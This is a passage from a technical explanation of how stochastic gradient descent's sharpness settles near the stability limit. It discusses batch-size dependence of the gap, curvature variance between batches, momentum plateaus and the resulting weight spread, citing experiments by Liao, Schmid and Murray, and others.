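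In their network tests, they mainly studied how the gap depends on batch size, measuring it from the full-batch sharpness of 207.8 instead of from 2/η. Between B = 50 and B = 1,000, the gap was proportional to B^(−1.27), while the predicted exponent was −1. The noise variance along u fell as B^(−1.21). Sampling without replacement explains a little of the difference from −1, since with N = 5,000 the expected exponent over that range is about −1.07. The product βσᵤ², rescaled to match the gap at B = 50, followed the gap closely at the other batch sizes.

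The formula's prediction for the absolute size of the gap remains untested. It needs α on the reference path, and the α measured at the weights SGD visited was often negative, which would give the gap the wrong sign. The formula also predicts that the gap grows in proportion to η when α, β and σᵤ² are fixed, but at B = 200 the measured gap shrank from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. Liao and colleagues attribute this to changes in α and β, since a smaller learning rate lets the network reach a sharper region. That is plausible, but it means that the formula alone does not predict whether the gap grows or shrinks when η changes.

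### Curvature that varies between batches

The noise ζ in that account has nothing to do with the curvature of the batch, so the stability limit along u remains at 2/η and the sharpness merely settles below it. Schmid and Murray emphasise a different effect, which lowers the limit itself. Let κ be the variance of the single-example curvature along u, divided by the square of its mean. A batch of B examples then has a curvature with mean S and variance κS²/B, and a step multiplies the variance along u by

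(1 − ηS)² + η²κS²/B

This factor reaches 1 at

S = 2/(η(1 + κ/B))

For the two examples with curvatures 1 and 3, κ is 0.25 and S is 2, so the limit on η is 0.8. For a single Gaussian input, κ is 2, which gives the mean-square limit of mini-batch regression.

Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E showed in 2018 that variation in curvature between batches can make SGD unstable at a minimum where full-batch descent is stable. Rotem Mulayoff and Tomer Michaeli later derived the exact condition for mean-square stability with any number of weights. They also proved that the condition is the same at minima where the gradients of single examples are not zero and so add noise. These results describe a fixed minimum, so they do not explain why a network's sharpness would rise to the stability limit or what would keep it there.

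Schmid and Murray subtract a further term, ηd/(2B), where d is the covariance between the slope of a single example's loss along u and the rate at which its curvature changes along u. This term vanishes when the model fits every example, which is why the analysis of a quadratic loss misses it. In the nonlinear network they tested, the extra term changed the limit by less than 1 per cent, and the main term correctly predicted how much batch noise lowered the limit.

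The two effects can operate together. If only the direction u mattered, the sharpness would settle at about

2/(η(1 + κ/B)) − ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

Schmid and Murray object to the restriction to one direction. In full-batch descent only u has any variance, because the other directions are stable and fluctuations along them die out. Mini-batch noise spreads the weights along many directions, and the push on the sharpness is then −½∇S·∇Tr(ΣH), which depends on all of Σ. If the other directions provided half of this push, x² would need to average only half as much along u, and the gap that Liao and colleagues derive would be twice as large. Schmid and Murray do not offer a complete replacement, but they say that a theory of the edge under SGD still has to include this coupling.

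The batch-size experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations, because for large batches the lower limit is below 2/η by about 2κ/(ηB), which is also a gap proportional to 1/B. The explanations differ in how the gap depends on η. At fixed κ, a lower limit gives a gap proportional to 1/η, while added noise at fixed α, β and σᵤ² gives a gap proportional to η. Liao and colleagues measured a gap proportional to η^(−0.47), which is between the two but shrinks as η grows, as it would with a lower limit. But κ can also change as the network moves, and they did not report it. For their convolutional network at B = 50, a lower limit could explain the whole drop from 200 to 131 only if κ were about 26, meaning that the standard deviation of the curvature of single examples was about five times its mean.

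Andreyev and Beneventano tried to reproduce the lower plateau of SGD with batches of 16 by adding three kinds of noise to full-batch descent. Giving the examples random Gaussian weights, which changes the curvature of each step's loss as well as its gradient, brought the sharpness down to a plateau well below 2/η. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not, whether the noise was equally strong in all directions or matched SGD's variance for each network parameter. This supports the view that variation in curvature matters. It does not rule out the mechanism of Liao and colleagues, because SGD's noise tends to be strong along the sharpest direction, while noise of the same total size that is equal in all directions puts only a tiny share of its variance there.

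It is also unclear where a typical run should settle between the mean-square limit and the Lyapunov threshold. For small κ/B, the two are equally far from 2/η, with the mean-square limit below it and the Lyapunov threshold above.

### Momentum moves the plateau in both directions

Cohen and colleagues found that networks trained with full-batch momentum sharpen until they reach the higher limit of 2(1 + m)/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports the opposite for small batches. The experiments used small image networks, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, and measured where batch sharpness levels off:

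| Batch size | Plateau of batch sharpness | Value at η = 0.004, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to about 16) | 2(1 − m)/η | 50 |
| Any, without momentum | 2/η | 500 |
| Large | 2(1 + m)/η | 950 |

Between the extremes, the plateau rises gradually over a broad range of batch sizes, and much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls in this range. Nesterov's variant has the same plateau for small batches. For large batches, its plateau levels off at 2(1 + m)/(η(1 + 2m)), which is about 340 in the example and below the value without momentum.

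The small-batch value agrees with the stability analysis, in which momentum SGD has nearly the same limit as plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − m). A direct comparison at B = 4 supports this, with momentum SGD at η = 0.001 and m = 0.9 reaching about the same sharpness as plain SGD at η = 0.01. The weights followed different paths, so the equivalence applies to the sharpness but not to the solution.

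After 75,000 steps with B = 16, η = 0.004 and m = 0.9, each of three changes again made the loss jump: raising m to 0.95, raising η to 0.0067, and reducing the batch size. Adding momentum to a small-batch run of plain SGD without lowering η is therefore the same kind of change as raising η. No one has proved that batch sharpness controls stability when there is momentum, and the main reason to use it there is that the plateaus agree with the formulas.

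### What the limit does to the spread

At this limit, the sharpness in the formula for the spread depends on the learning rate as well as the loss. For example, η = 0.01 with B = 50 and η = 0.1 with B = 500 have the same ratio η/B, but the stability limit 2/η is 200 for the first and 20 for the second. A network that sharpens up to the limit will end up with very different curvatures in the two cases, so the ratio rule cannot give the right spread for both. A larger η and a smaller B both lead to flatter regions, as the experiments with image classifiers suggested, but not necessarily through η/B.

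The rule is least accurate along the sharpest direction. For the fully connected network of Liao and colleagues at B = 50, ηS is 1.908, and the exact one-weight formula gives a spread about 22 times the small-step value. For the convolutional network, ηS is 1.31 and the factor is about 3. Variation in curvature between batches would raise both factors. The error is much smaller in directions where ηλ is small, apart from the extra noise that displacements along the steep directions create.

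The diffusion approximation with constant noise gives the wrong spread here and omits the mechanism that stops the sharpening. It predicts a spread along u of ησᵤ²/(2S), which narrows as S grows, so the push towards lower curvature weakens while the sharpening continues. With η = 0.01, σᵤ² = 0.2, 2α/β = 0.0001 and α and β held constant, the two forces balance at S = 10, but this balance is unstable. Just above it, the spread is too narrow to offset the sharpening, and S rises without limit. Under the exact formula, the spread narrows only until S = 1/η = 100, then widens again as the steps overshoot. It returns to the balance value of 0.0001 near S = 189, where any further rise in S widens the spread and so pushes S back down.

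Some networks never reach the limit of stability. Researchers have mainly observed the plateaus in small image classifiers with a squared loss, where computing Hessians is practical. When Liao and colleagues trained their convolutional network with the cross-entropy loss on the same 5,000 images, the sharpness peaked at about 85 to 105, well below the limit of 200, and then fell to between 14 and 18 by step 15,000. Changing the batch size, even to the full batch, made no meaningful difference. At the final sharpness, ηS is less than 0.2, and the small-step formula for one weight is accurate to within 10 per cent even along the sharpest direction.
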